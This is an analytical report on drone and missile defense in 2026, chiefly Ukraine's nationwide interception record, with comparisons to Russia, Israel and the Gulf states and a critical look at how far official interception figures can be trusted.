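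Sensors have already become that much cheaper in one case. Microphones cover Ukraine for less than €50 million. At the same cost per square kilometer, a network covering the contiguous United States would cost about €635 million. The cheapest cruise missile defense that CBO considered would cost more than a hundred times as much, although that figure includes interceptors, whose cost is harder to reduce.

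## What Ukraine's nationwide defense has and has not protected

Ukraine is the fullest test so far of drone defense over a large, populated country. Besides its network of microphones, it has thousands of cheap interceptors, which its crews use almost every night against an enemy that can send drones to any region. The 2026 figures indicate roughly how much such a defense can stop and whom it leaves exposed.

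### The layers and who gets them

Ukraine began the war in 2022 with mostly Soviet equipment. Terzi and Khomovska (2026), writing for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research center, count about 250 launchers for long-range S-300 missiles, 72 for Buk missiles and roughly 40 combat-ready fighter aircraft. By early 2026, Russia had launched more than 73,870 Shahed-type drones and 8,180 missiles. Ukraine could never have afforded to fire a large missile at each one, so it now tries to use the cheapest weapon that can stop each kind of target.

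Ukraine keeps its Patriot missiles for the hardest targets. No other weapon has a confirmed success against Russia's ballistic missiles, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine needs help against Russian missiles now* (2026). Western-supplied fighters, mainly F-16s and Mirage 2000s, stop most of the cruise missiles, according to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (2026), which is based on the Ukrainian air force's reports. Fighters also hunt drones. In September they flew about 1,300 air-cover sorties, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Effective Is Ukraine's Air Defense?*.

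Ukraine relies on jammers, shoulder-fired missiles and mobile gun teams against slower drones. Sweden has begun to supply truck-mounted 40 mm guns that can reach 12 km, about six times the machine-gun range assumed earlier.

Interceptor drones are the newest large layer. By April they were destroying one in three aerial targets, according to an investor quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), though it is unclear whether that is a third of the targets Ukraine destroyed or of all those it faced. Pilots steer most interceptors by hand and use thermal cameras to find drones at night. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026) explains that an interceptor is only slightly faster than a Shahed, so even a small error in predicting the Shahed's route can cause a miss.

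In a trial, Ukraine also lets companies form their own air defense groups. Kabachynskyi (2026), in *How Ukraine Plans to Intercept 95% of Russian Air Threats*, reports that 27 companies had joined by spring. They train staff and buy interceptor drones, jammers, radars and automated gun turrets, and the military gives them machine guns and explosives. Groups in the Kharkiv and Odesa regions had destroyed about 20 drones, some of them reconnaissance models. Russia was launching more than that every three hours in May, so the groups had made almost no difference nationally, though they may matter a good deal to nearby factories.

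Ukraine does not publish a defended asset list. Terzi and Khomovska say that it learned to defend selectively, putting critical infrastructure and population centers first, and that much of the detail is secret. Some of the pattern is still visible, such as the more than a dozen automated turrets in Kyiv built to shoot down drones. Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* that the government has also told regional and local authorities to help pay for the air defense units in their areas. This brings in money the air force doesn't have but favors places with a large budget or a rich employer, which is the problem Bier's model predicts when towns defend themselves separately.

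Terzi and Khomovska argue that the best measure of the whole system is throughput, the number of targets it can handle in a short time without losing track of priorities. Over the Black Sea, up to 50 drones sometimes arrive within 30 seconds, and interceptor pilots have no landmarks to steer by.

### The record for 2026

Welsch reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XV* that Russia sent more than 100 drones on each of 21 nights in January and 27 nights in March. Russia launched 6,603 drones and missiles in March, the highest monthly total of the war until then, including 982 within 24 hours on 23 and 24 March. It launched 6,722 in April and 7,717 in May.

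The table counts only long-range drones, including decoys, except that the shares stopped in December and February also include missiles. Those two shares are official figures given by CEPA. For November, Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, added up the air force's daily reports. The December launches come from Anokhin (2026), *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Welsch gives the February launches and all the figures for March to July. The August launches come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026*. The Shahed Tracker project calculated the August share, which Conflict Intelligence Team reports in *Dispatch, Sep 3–7, 2026*.

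| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 80% | about 1,020 |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 86% | about 730 |
| March | 6,462 | 90% | 671 |
| April | 6,583 | 89% | 722 |
| May | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June | 5,744 | 90% | 571 |
| July | 4,861 | 87% | about 640 |
| August | 4,943 | 83% | about 840 |
| November | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 |

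Small changes in the share of drones stopped make a large difference to the number that get through. If the share falls from 90% to 60%, the defense stops a third fewer drones and lets through four times as many, 400 of every 1,000 instead of 100. Russia launched 14% fewer drones in November than in May, but 79% more got through.

#### Spring

The defense improved faster than the attacks grew. Over the four months before Kabachynskyi's report, deliveries of interceptor drones rose 2.6-fold and their success rate against Shaheds doubled, while Russia increased its monthly launches by 35%. In March, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian companies could make 2,000 interceptors a day. The Defense Ministry aimed to stop 95% of drones and missiles. At May's rate of attack, each extra percentage point in the interception rate meant about 75 fewer drones getting through each month.

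Welsch found that Ukraine's defense stopped a larger share of drones on the heaviest nights than on ordinary ones. Large raids did not overwhelm it, and at least in the short term, Russia did not raise its success rate by sending several hundred more propeller drones at once.

#### Summer and autumn

Jet-powered drones ended the improvement. Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones*. In August it launched more than 2,800, about 57% of that month's total. The air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that Ukraine was stopping 90 to 95% of propeller drones but only about 60% of jets. Conflict Intelligence Team attributes the fall in the overall rate to the larger share of jets, not to crews getting worse at stopping propeller drones.

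Interceptor drones had been the cheapest part of the defense, but jet-powered drones made them much less useful. Ukraine turned more to fighter aircraft, and Meanwhile in Ukraine's *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (2026) also emphasizes their growing role. Owl Insight's figures show that in November Ukraine shot down 2,062 of 2,809 jet-powered drones, or 73%, and 89% of the other drones. The rate of 77% in the last full week of November and the 80% that Drapatyi reported a week later suggest that the recovery was continuing.

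Ukraine's nationwide defense had not yet regained the level of protection it provided in spring. Russia was launching more drones again, and more got through in November than in any other month in the table.

### How far to trust the percentages

Nearly all these figures come from the Ukrainian air force, which counts both the drones Russia launches and the drones it stops. Welsch compared his totals with a CSIS assessment covering more than two years and found a difference of 1.6%. This close match is good evidence that the totals are added up correctly, but weaker evidence that the original reports are right, because anyone counting Russian launches over Ukraine has to depend heavily on the same air force.

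The August figures are inconsistent. If Russia launched 2,800 jet-powered Shaheds and Ukraine stopped 60% of them, about 1,120 got through. But Shahed Tracker's overall rate of 83% stopped implies that only about 840 drones of all types got through. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) lists 1,460 jet-powered Shaheds, which is 52% of 2,800. Jamming may account for the difference between 52% and 60%, but it can't explain why the estimate for jet-powered Shaheds that got through is higher than the estimate for all drones.

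If the overall rate of 83% is right, and Ukraine stopped 95% of the propeller drones in August, it also stopped about 74% of the jets that month, the same as in November. Most of the apparent improvement since August may therefore come from a spokesman's rough estimate. The improvement in the last week of November and the first week of December is more likely to be real, though two weeks is a short time.

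Other official numbers have similar gaps and inconsistencies. For September, the air force published how many drones it had destroyed but not how many Russia had launched, so UNITED24 Media could not calculate an interception rate. The news agency UNN's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* (2026) put the share of ordinary drones stopped at 95 to 99% in late November, when the military's weekly figure was 91%. Owl Insight's tally for November lists at least 159 missiles launched and at least 194 shot down, which is impossible. Counts of the targets destroyed by interceptor drones also vary widely. Harasym and colleagues give a total of more than 3,500 by May, but the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed more than 33,000 for March alone. Fedorov's figure includes small drones at the front, which must make up most of it, because Russia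 launched only 6,462 long-range drones that month.

Ukraine's air force, like any at war, has reasons to exaggerate its success. But it has also published bad results, including 60% against jets and a night when it stopped no ballistic missiles, so it isn't simply inventing good ones. It also has a reason to admit failures, because it needs to show allies that it is short of weapons. The spring rise and summer fall are large enough to believe, but a difference of one or two points between months is too small to rely on.

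#### Decoys

Decoys, which carry little or no explosive, make up 35 to 40% of the drones in large attacks, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed.

Suppose Russia launches 1,000 drones, 350 of them decoys, and Ukraine stops 900. The published interception rate would be 90%, whatever the mix of decoys and armed drones among those 900. If Ukraine stops every decoy, it stops only 550 of the 650 armed drones, or 85%, and 100 warheads get through. If it stops both kinds at the same rate, 65 warheads get through. Crews that recognized the decoys and ignored them could concentrate on the armed drones, but the published rate would then be at most 65%, even if they stopped every warhead.

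#### Drones stopped and harm prevented

A drone that gets through does not always hit anything. In October 2025, 1,077 drones got through and Welsch counted 979 places struck. By May, those figures had fallen to 634 and 458. The number of places struck fell by more than half while Russia was launching more drones, which is better evidence of protection than the interception rate alone. The count doesn't measure damage, because a hit on a shed and a hit on a power station each count as one place, and Ukraine restricts what people may report about damage to avoid helping Russian planners.

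A drone that Ukraine stops can still do harm. The official totals of stopped drones include those jammed as well as those shot down, and both kinds can cause damage when they fall. Russian forces have also tried to keep the Kharkiv region under an air raid alert around the clock by sending one or two drones at a time. Even if Ukraine shot down every one, the alerts would disrupt people's sleep and work.

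Interception rates for long-range drones also exclude missiles, glide bombs and small drones near the front, all of which can cause heavy losses even while those rates improve. May had the best drone interception rate since February 2025 but also the most civilian casualties of any month in four years.

### Kyiv, the border and the front

The monthly interception rates are national. The best regional measure is the number of days on which authorities reported damage.

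In March, the Kharkiv region reported damage on 26 days, Odesa on 21, Chernihiv on 19 and the Kyiv region on only eight. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026) reports that in June, attacks hit the city of Kharkiv or its surroundings on 28 days out of 30, while western Ukraine reported no strikes. Adding up the days with reported damage for every region gives 160 in March, 177 in June and 233 in July. An average of about five regions a day therefore reported damage in March, and seven or eight did in July.

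These numbers show that people living near Russia or the front faced attacks much more often than people in Kyiv, where the danger came mainly from a few very large raids a month. The numbers are not adjusted for population, and they count a day with one damaged roof the same as a day with a hundred.

Ukraine also stopped a larger share of drones on three nights in June and early July when Russia aimed mainly at Kyiv, intercepting 93 to 96% compared with an average of 90% for all of June. Welsch reports lower rates on nights when Russia sent fewer drones to scattered targets. If June had three raids of 600 drones each and Ukraine stopped 95% of those drones, it must have stopped only about 88% of the rest to match the monthly average. A drone on any other night would then have been more than twice as likely to get through as one in those raids.

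Kyiv's stronger defenses probably explain part of that gap, but at least two other factors contribute. Drones heading for Kyiv usually fly a long way over Ukrainian territory and pass several groups of defenders, while those heading for Kharkiv may cross the border only minutes before they arrive. Large raids also contain many decoys. The figures don't separate these effects, so they don't show how much safer Kharkiv would be with Kyiv's weapons.

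Villages are harder still to assess, because nobody reports an interception rate for them. A village in central Ukraine has no battery of its own, but it benefits whenever a crew stops a drone farther east. This is the shared protection in Powell's model, and much of Ukraine's success probably comes from it, though villages near the border get far less of it.

Places close to the front face weapons that the drone defense was not built to stop. Russia dropped nearly 8,000 glide bombs in March and about 7,000 in April. These are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and guidance. Aircraft release them from a distance, and Ukraine has no direct countermeasure. Most fall on the front line, but newer versions can reach 120 to 150 km behind it. Pavlohrad, about 80 km from the front, was hit repeatedly in July. Welsch cites a count of around 12,000 strikes of all kinds on Sumy between January and early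 July. Small drones also threaten towns such as Kherson.

Under a proposal called SkyShield, about 120 European fighter jets would patrol western Ukraine. Chatham House says they could protect roughly 30% of the country's territory from most threats. The west had no strikes in June, but the patrols could let Ukraine move its own weapons east, where people need them more. Only Ukraine had formally endorsed the plan by late July, because other governments feared a direct clash with Russia.

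### Drones and ballistic missiles

Ukraine's success against drones does not extend to the fastest missiles. The table gives Welsch's figures for spring and summer.

| Month | Ballistic missiles launched | Share stopped | Cruise missiles launched | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 42 | 35% | 98 | 89% |
| April | 48 | 17% | 91 | 89% |
| May | 92 | 26% | 120 | 78% |
| June | 94 | 41% | 82 | 79% |
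| July | 123 | 28% | 253 | 68% |

Zelensky said in February that about 80% of Ukraine's territory had no protection against ballistic missiles. The unprotected share of the population is probably smaller, since it makes sense to put the few Patriot batteries near large cities. But a battery protects a city only while it has interceptors to fire. Ukraine stopped 44% of the ballistic missiles in the raid of 15 June, 17% on 2 July and none of the 29 on the night of 5–6 July.

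Ihnat had warned in May that some launchers were half-empty, according to AFP's *Ukraine can down Russian drones en masse. But missiles are a problem* (2026). A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and it can take several to stop one ballistic missile. Chatham House estimates that Russia makes 1,440 ballistic missiles a year and the United States makes 650 Patriot interceptors. Even if Ukraine received every new interceptor and each one hit, it could stop fewer than half of the missiles Russia makes. Other countries also want the interceptors, and the United States and its allies used about 1,700 in the first five weeks of their war with Iran.

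In mid-May, Russia fired 675 drones and 56 missiles in a seven-hour attack centered on Kyiv, a well-defended city, and 22 drones and 15 missiles got through. Those 22 drones would have carried at most 1.1 tonnes of explosive, at 50 kg each. The 15 missiles, with warheads of 400 to 500 kg, would have carried 6 to 7.5 tonnes. An adviser to the defense minister said that the missiles did the real damage.

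Welsch estimates that drones delivered only 28% of the explosive that got past the defense over the whole of July, compared with about 40% in 2025. This suggests that failures of drone defense don't explain all the destruction in Ukrainian cities, and that good drone defenses may not keep a country safe from an enemy that also has missiles.

Russia uses the two threats together. Its raids usually open with hundreds of drones and decoys meant to saturate the defenses, according to a Breaking Defense report on an analysis by RUSI, a London think tank. RUSI also found that Ukraine had changed its fighter tactics and armed other types of aircraft to make interceptions cheaper. When a gun team or an interceptor drone stops an attacking drone, Ukraine doesn't have to use an air-defense missile on it. Cheap local defenses can therefore help people far away, provided that the missiles they save go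 where they are needed.

### What Russia chose to attack

During the winter of 2025–26, Russia concentrated its attacks on a few important points in the power system. In March it spread them over more regions and added water supplies, railways and ports as targets. Attacks on locomotives and freight cars rose from about 42 a month in the second half of 2025 to about 75 a month in early 2026. Russia attacked ports more than 180 times in the first three months of 2026, compared with around 150 times in all of 2025.

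Many later targets had little protection. By the time of Welsch's report on July, Russia had destroyed more than 200 filling stations, around 80 of them in the Kharkiv region. ISW reported that from late summer Russia increasingly struck shopping centers, food warehouses and other private businesses. Ukraine has far too many such places to defend each one.

The timing fits the idea that strong defenses push an attacker toward weaker places, but it also fits other explanations. Filling stations supply the army as well as civilians, and Russia may be attacking shops and warehouses to wear down the population, whether or not power stations are well defended. Russia also had more drones in spring than in winter, so it could add new targets without giving up old ones.

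The clearest case of possible switching is from cities to the front line. Russian launches against cities and infrastructure fell by almost a quarter between May and June, and the Ukrainian air force suspected that Russia was sending more Shaheds to the front, where they are harder to intercept. A Russian military blogger gave a similar explanation, pointing to the declining success of long-range strikes. Powell's model would predict such a shift. A month later, however, Welsch concluded that use at the front could not account for such a sharp drop, and that the main reason was probably Russian factories changing over to jets. Displacement remains plausible, but Welsch's finding weakens the case for it.

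Meanwhile, Russia kept attacking the places that Ukraine defended best. Rannou (2026) reports in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* that more than 630 drones appeared over the city between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. From 27 August, Russia attacked the capital by day as well as by night. ISW judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 29, 2026* that Russia was probably trying to exhaust the city's defenders. Welsch adds that Moscow may expect pressure on the capital to break the country's will to resist. An attacker who believes this will accept heavy losses to reach Kyiv, like the attacker in Bier's model who still prefers the parliament.

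Russia kept attacking the Odesa region but changed the weapons it used. The region reported much less damage in May, and Welsch thought better air defense was one likely reason. In July, however, it was attacked on a record number of nights. By early August, Russia was using almost only jet-powered Geran-4 drones in some attacks there, along with the Banderol, a cheap cross between a drone and a cruise missile. About 90% of Ukraine's grain and oilseed exports pass through the region's ports, so attacking a less defended place would not have served the same purpose.

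These choices had uneven effects. Regional officials said the loss of filling stations had not caused a general fuel crisis, partly because drivers could go elsewhere. The power system has fared much worse, although Ukraine gives it priority. Generating capacity has fallen from 54.5 GW before 2014 to about 12 GW. Russian occupation accounts for some of that loss, but air attacks have destroyed or damaged most of the country's energy infrastructure.

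In the single-strike models, the attacker chooses between the defended place and the undefended one. Russia had about 5,000 to 7,500 drones a month and could attack both. Improving a city's defense reduced the damage from each raid there, but Ukraine could not count on the raids stopping, and the filling stations still had no defense.

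## How results differ between large and small countries

Russia is about 28 times as large as Ukraine, which is about 27 times as large as Israel. Russia and Israel have both faced large drone attacks, as have the small, rich Arab states of the Persian Gulf since February 2026. A smaller country has less ground to cover, so it should be able to protect its people better for the same money. The records only partly support this, because the countries also differ in warning time, wealth, allies and the number of drones they face.

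### Russia

On the morning of 16 November 2026, the Russian military said it had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight, the most in any night of the war until then, according to ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) gives 1,441 for the following night, a new record. The newspaper's total of the Defense Ministry's daily claims is more than 122,000 drones shot down in 2026, over 54 regions and three seas. The daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500 in November.

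Owl Insight points out that the ministry publishes only the number of drones it destroyed, so these figures can't show how well the defense works. A record number shot down may mostly reflect a record number launched by Ukraine. Thomas Withington, an associate fellow at RUSI, told the Associated Press that, as a rule of thumb, 10% of drones get through and hit their targets. If Russia stopped the other 90%, about 150 got through on the night of 15–16 November and about 1,760 in the whole month, which is about 50% more than got through in Ukraine. If it stopped only 80%, the monthly figure was nearly 4,000.

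Withington also said that Russia, like many countries, did not necessarily design its air defenses to protect its whole territory. It built them to stop aircraft, air-launched weapons and ballistic missiles. Ukrainian drones cruise at only about 150 km/h, but they fly very low. By the formula used earlier, covering Russia would take at least 2,630 radars with a 50 km range, compared with 93 for Ukraine.

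In one recent attack, drones hit an oil refinery in Omsk, a Siberian city about 2,500 km from the border. A drone flying at 150 km/h would take nearly 17 hours to cover that distance. A large country should have many chances to stop such a drone, but only if it has defenses along the route. Suppose Ukraine had 93 interceptor sites spread evenly over its territory, each with a reach of 50 km. A drone flying 600 km into the country would come within reach of about nine. If Russia spread the same number of sites over its own territory, a drone flying to Omsk would come within reach of only one or two.

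To raise that to nine, Russia would need about 630 sites. That is seven times as many as Ukraine rather than 28 times, because the longer flight makes up for some of the thinner coverage. A town 100 km inside the border doesn't benefit from a longer flight, so giving it the same protection as a Ukrainian town at that distance would take the full 28 times as many sites if Russia spread them evenly. Russia can instead put almost no sites in its far east and more in the southwest, where the drones come from. In its reports, the ministry most often names Belgorod, Kursk and Bryansk, all regions on the Ukrainian border.

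Russia has prioritized defending Moscow since early in the war. The city's mayor said that about 600 drones flew toward the Moscow region on the night of 15–16 November and that defenders stopped 191 on the approach to the city, according to h.ua's *Росія заявила про збиття 1336 українських безпілотників за ніч* (2026). He reported no damage or casualties. Moscow and its surrounding region hold roughly 15% of Russia's people on 0.3% of its land, so concentrating weapons there makes sense under the total-loss standard. The case is weaker for Vladimir Putin's residence at Valdai, where Russia had built 16 more air-defense towers, h.ua reported in October.

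Aris (2026), in *Russia is too big to be able to defend itself*, argues that Russia cannot make its missile defenses as dense as Ukraine's, which cover a much smaller area. The arithmetic supports this, but part of the shortage is Russia's own choice. Aris notes that Russia has often fired its S-300 and S-400 missiles at ground targets, which leaves fewer for air defense. Size also can't explain the failures at heavily defended sites. Drones keep setting fire to refineries despite extra defenses, and on 16 November one damaged the well-protected Kerch Bridge to Crimea. Withington's explanation is that refineries are large and easy to hit, and that Ukraine has learned how each Russian system works.

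### Drones launched from inside Russia

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. *Integrating Active, Passive, and Offensive Defense* (Fainberg, Peleg and Fadlon, 2025) reports that Ukraine had smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia, and that Ukrainian sources claimed the drones hit tens of strategic bombers. Russia then had to move some of its air defenses to protect sites at home.

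Border radars could not have helped, because the drones crossed the border as cargo. A small drone that takes off 5 km from a base and flies at 100 km/h arrives in three minutes. Only weapons already at the base can stop it, so Russia would have to defend each site separately. Police and customs officers can protect every site at once by finding the drones before launch, so they are another example of shared protection in Powell's sense.

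Smuggling also limits the size of an attack. The June 2025 operation used about a hundred drones, and Fainberg and colleagues note that such operations remain exceptional. By late 2026, Ukraine was sending more than ten times as many by air in a single night. A perimeter that cannot stop smuggled drones may still save many lives by stopping most of those sent by air, though it fails the every-site standard.

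### Israel

Israel has about 10 million people on roughly 22,000 km², and it has spent decades building air defenses in layers. Its best-known system, Iron Dome, was built to stop short-range rockets. An unguided rocket burns its fuel in the first seconds of flight, and after that gravity and air resistance determine its path. Radar tracks the first part of that path, a computer calculates where the rocket will land, and operators hold their fire if that is open ground. Fainberg and colleagues describe this selective interception as a way to balance the high price of interceptors against the catastrophe that one successful strike could cause.

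If 100 unguided rockets fall at random on a district where buildings cover a quarter of the ground, the defenders need to stop only about 25. Guidance removes much of this advantage, because a rocket that can steer toward a building rarely lands in a field. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, spent years converting unguided rockets into guided ones.

The saving is even smaller against drones. A drone can turn at any time, so defenders can infer little about its target from its course over empty ground. At 180 km/h, a drone 10 km from each of three towns could reach any of them in less than four minutes. The defenders can wait to see which town it heads for, but they then have less time to shoot and fewer weapons within range. If all 100 drones could reach a town, the defenders have to plan to stop all 100, four times as many as in the rocket example.

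Israel's results have depended heavily on where the drones came from. In April 2024, Iran sent about 170 drones along with its missiles, and the Israeli military said none of the drones reached Israeli territory. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran sent about a thousand drones, and the military said it stopped more than 99% of them. A drone flying at 180 km/h needs more than five hours to cover the roughly 1,000 km from Iran. Fainberg and colleagues explain that these long flights gave Israel time to detect the drones and stop them far away, often by jamming, which saved interceptors and avoided nationwide sirens.

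Drones from Lebanon gave Israel much less time. In October 2024, a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at a base near Binyamina, roughly 60 km from the border, or about 20 minutes away at the same speed. More time doesn't guarantee an interception, though. In July 2024, crews detected a drone from Yemen during its flight of many hours but failed to identify it as a threat, and it killed a man in Tel Aviv.

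Iran attacked Israel again in 2026. Jalal (2026), in *DATA*, counts about 765 drones launched at Israel between 28 February and 7 April but doesn't give the share that Israel stopped. The claimed interception rates for 2024 and 2025 are therefore the best available, but they come from a military that has an incentive to report success.

Even a country as small as Israel has to choose what to defend first, and it does not protect everyone equally. Civil-defense officials in both Israel and Ukraine told Fainberg and colleagues that air defenses sometimes cover outlying communities less well, and some people have moved away from border areas as a result.

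### The Gulf states

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and within hours Iran attacked Arab states across the Gulf, several of which host American forces. Large attacks stopped with a ceasefire on 8 April. By June, the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council said they had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Large attacks resumed in the summer. Al-Monitor's *Gulf nations attacked after US strikes Iranian island* (2026) shows that Bahrain and Kuwait were still reporting attacks in November.

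The United Arab Emirates (UAE) published the most useful figures. By 10 March it had detected 1,475 drones and intercepted 1,385, or 94%, while the other 90 fell inside the country, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026). The daily rate varied widely, and on 10 March the UAE intercepted only 26 of 35.

A few bad days can account for much of the harm. On 1 March, 21 drones hit civilian targets in the UAE, killing three workers and injuring 58 people, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), from the defense publisher Janes. That was half of the deaths and nearly half of the injuries the UAE had reported by 10 March, although its defenses stopped about 94% of the drones on 1 March too.

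Binnie notes in a later article that after 10 March the UAE no longer said how many drones and missiles it had stopped, only how many it had "engaged". The total reached 2,256 drones by 8 April, according to the state news agency WAM (2026). By then, Iranian attacks of all kinds had killed ten civilians and injured 224 people. If the UAE was still stopping 94% of drones, almost 140 landed in the country.

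Qatar did worse against far fewer drones. It intercepted 11 of the first 17, and one of the others was aimed at an early-warning radar (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Qatar Sends Identical Message to UN, UNSC Concerning Iranian Attack*). By 3 March it had intercepted 24 of 39, or 62% (Mills, 2026, *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries*). Later that month, Qatari officials said they were stopping more than 90% of all missiles and drones (Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi, 2026, *The U.S./Israel War against Iran and its Implications on GCC Security*). Most of those weapons were missiles, so the combined rate could be high even if the rate for drones was much lower. If Qatar kept stopping 97% of missiles and 62% of drones, its overall rate would still be about 88%.

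Kuwait and Bahrain published figures only for what they intercepted. On 3 March, Kuwait reported 384 drones "monitored and intercepted", which would mean that none got through, but according to Argus, drones hit its international airport repeatedly over the following month. On 8 April, Kuwait reported intercepting 28 drones, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Intercepts 28 Drones in Wave of Attacks, Damage Reported to Infrastructure* (2026) reported damage to oil installations, power stations and desalination plants that day. Successful interceptions also caused damage. Argus reports that drone debris put seven power lines out of service and caused partial blackouts. Falling debris is more likely to hit something important in a small, densely built country.

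Saudi Arabia gave no official totals. Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* counts about 612 drones launched at the country by mid-April, while Jalal counts 846 by 7 April.

#### Which civilian sites Iran hit

Many of the civilian sites were places people depend on for work, travel or water. In the UAE, they included Abu Dhabi's airport, the port of Jebel Ali, gas plants and data centers. In Kuwait, Iranian weapons hit the airport, refineries, desalination plants and residential buildings. In Bahrain, they hit a refinery, apartment buildings, a hotel and telecommunications sites. Attacks on the ports of Duqm and Salalah in Oman killed and injured foreign workers. Qatar stopped production at Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant.

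On 17 May, during the ceasefire, one of three drones got through and struck a generator at the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant, outside the inner perimeter. All three came from Iraq rather than Iran, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 6 UAVs over 48 hours* (2026). A small country can have enemies on more than one side, so it can't always save money by guarding only one stretch of its border.

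*The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026), by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 172 attacks on nonmilitary infrastructure in the six Gulf states between 28 February and 30 July. Over 70% of them caused damage. Saudi Arabia, the largest of the six, did best, intercepting 18 of 27 attacks, compared with nine of 49 in the UAE and five of 43 in Kuwait.

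ACLED counts attacks, each of which may involve several drones or missiles, so these figures are not drone interception rates. They probably also make the defenses look worse than they were, because the target is obvious when an attack sets fire to a refinery but may never be known when a drone is shot down 50 km away.

Iran's choice of targets plausibly explains the Saudi result. Of the 27 attacks there, 22 were on energy sites. Iran wanted to hit a limited number of large oil facilities, which Saudi Arabia could defend without covering the desert between them. Its defenses were far from perfect, and one coordinated attack in April cut oil production by 600,000 barrels a day, according to ACLED (2026).

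The later attacks had more to do with diplomacy than with air defense. After Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 17 June, ACLED recorded no attacks on nonmilitary infrastructure in the UAE, Qatar or Oman, but ten in Kuwait and seven in Bahrain. The UAE had been restoring flights and trade with Iran, and Qatar and Oman were mediating, while Kuwait and Bahrain had attacked Iran in early July. A government that looked only at the falling number of strikes might wrongly attribute the decline to its air defenses.

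### How much size explains

Governments rarely publish how many air-defense weapons they have or where they are. The last column of the table is therefore a crude substitute for defense per square kilometer. It is the number of drones each country says it stopped, divided by the number of days and the country's area. Areas and population densities are rounded. The Russian and Ukrainian rows come from Owl Insight's tally, the Israeli row from Jalal, and the Gulf rows from Mills, except for the two Saudi Arabian counts.

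| Country | Area (km²) | People per km² | Period in 2026 | Drones launched | Drones stopped | Share stopped | Stopped per day per 100,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17,100,000 | 8 | November | not published | 15,848 | unknown | 3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,150,000 | 16 | 28 February to April | 612–846 | not published | unknown | unknown |
| Ukraine | 603,700 | 65 | November | 6,421 | 5,284 | 82% | 29 |
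| UAE | 83,600 | 130 | 28 February–3 March | 812 | 755 | 93% | 226 |
| Israel | 22,000 | 450 | 28 February–7 April | about 765 | not published | unknown | unknown |
| Kuwait | 17,800 | 280 | 28 February–3 March | not published | 384 | unknown | 540 |
| Qatar | 11,600 | 270 | 28 February–3 March | 39 | 24 | 62% | 52 |
| Bahrain | 790 | 2,000 | 28 February–3 March | not published | 91 | unknown | 2,900 |

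Russia stopped three times as many drones a day as Ukraine, but only about a tenth as many per square kilometer. The smallest countries stopped the most drones per square kilometer. That doesn't prove they had the most defensive weapons per square kilometer, because the number of drones stopped also depends on the number sent. Qatar's figure, for example, is low mainly because it faced few attacks.

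The share of drones stopped doesn't closely follow a country's size. The UAE stopped 93%, but Qatar, with a seventh of the area, stopped 62%. Qatar's figure is based on only 39 drones, and eight more interceptions would have brought it level with Ukraine's. The table has only three usable percentages, none of them independently checked, so it can't establish a precise relationship between area and success.

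Part of the gap between the UAE and Ukraine also comes from the types of drone they faced. Ukraine's 82% includes jet-powered drones. If most of Iran's drones were propeller-driven, the fairer comparison is between the UAE's 93% and the 89% of propeller drones that Ukraine stopped. That four-point difference is small, considering that Ukraine is seven times as large as the UAE, much poorer, and in the fifth year of a war.

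Warning time probably matters more than area. Israel is the best evidence, because its area was the same whether the drones came from Iran or Lebanon, and it did very well against the large raids from Iran, which took hours to arrive. Small countries usually have little warning unless their enemies are far away or other countries help. In April 2024 the United States, Britain, France, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE gave Israel some help, which in effect let it begin its defense well outside its borders.

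*Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) reports that Kuwait also received help, including a British short-range air-defense system. But allies have their own priorities. ACLED mentions reports that American forces let through some weapons that did not threaten American troops.

Size most clearly affects what a country can afford. At the widest spacing, a nationwide version of CBO's small-drone defense would cost about $18,000 per square kilometer a year. Based on rounded national income figures, the total would be about 12% of Russia's economy, 5 or 6% of Ukraine's, 0.3% of the UAE's, and less than 0.1% of Israel's. Cheaper equipment would lower all four percentages without changing their order. Israel could buy a thin layer of defense everywhere and still have money for thicker layers around its cities. Russia would have to leave most of its land uncovered, even if it had no other use for its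 missiles.

All the small countries in the table are also rich, so their records can't show how a small, poor country would do. Iraqi Kurdistan may be the closest case. Attacks there continued after the April ceasefire, and on 17 April a drone killed a child in a camp for Iranian Kurds, according to Long War Journal. Iraq has not published how many drones it faced.

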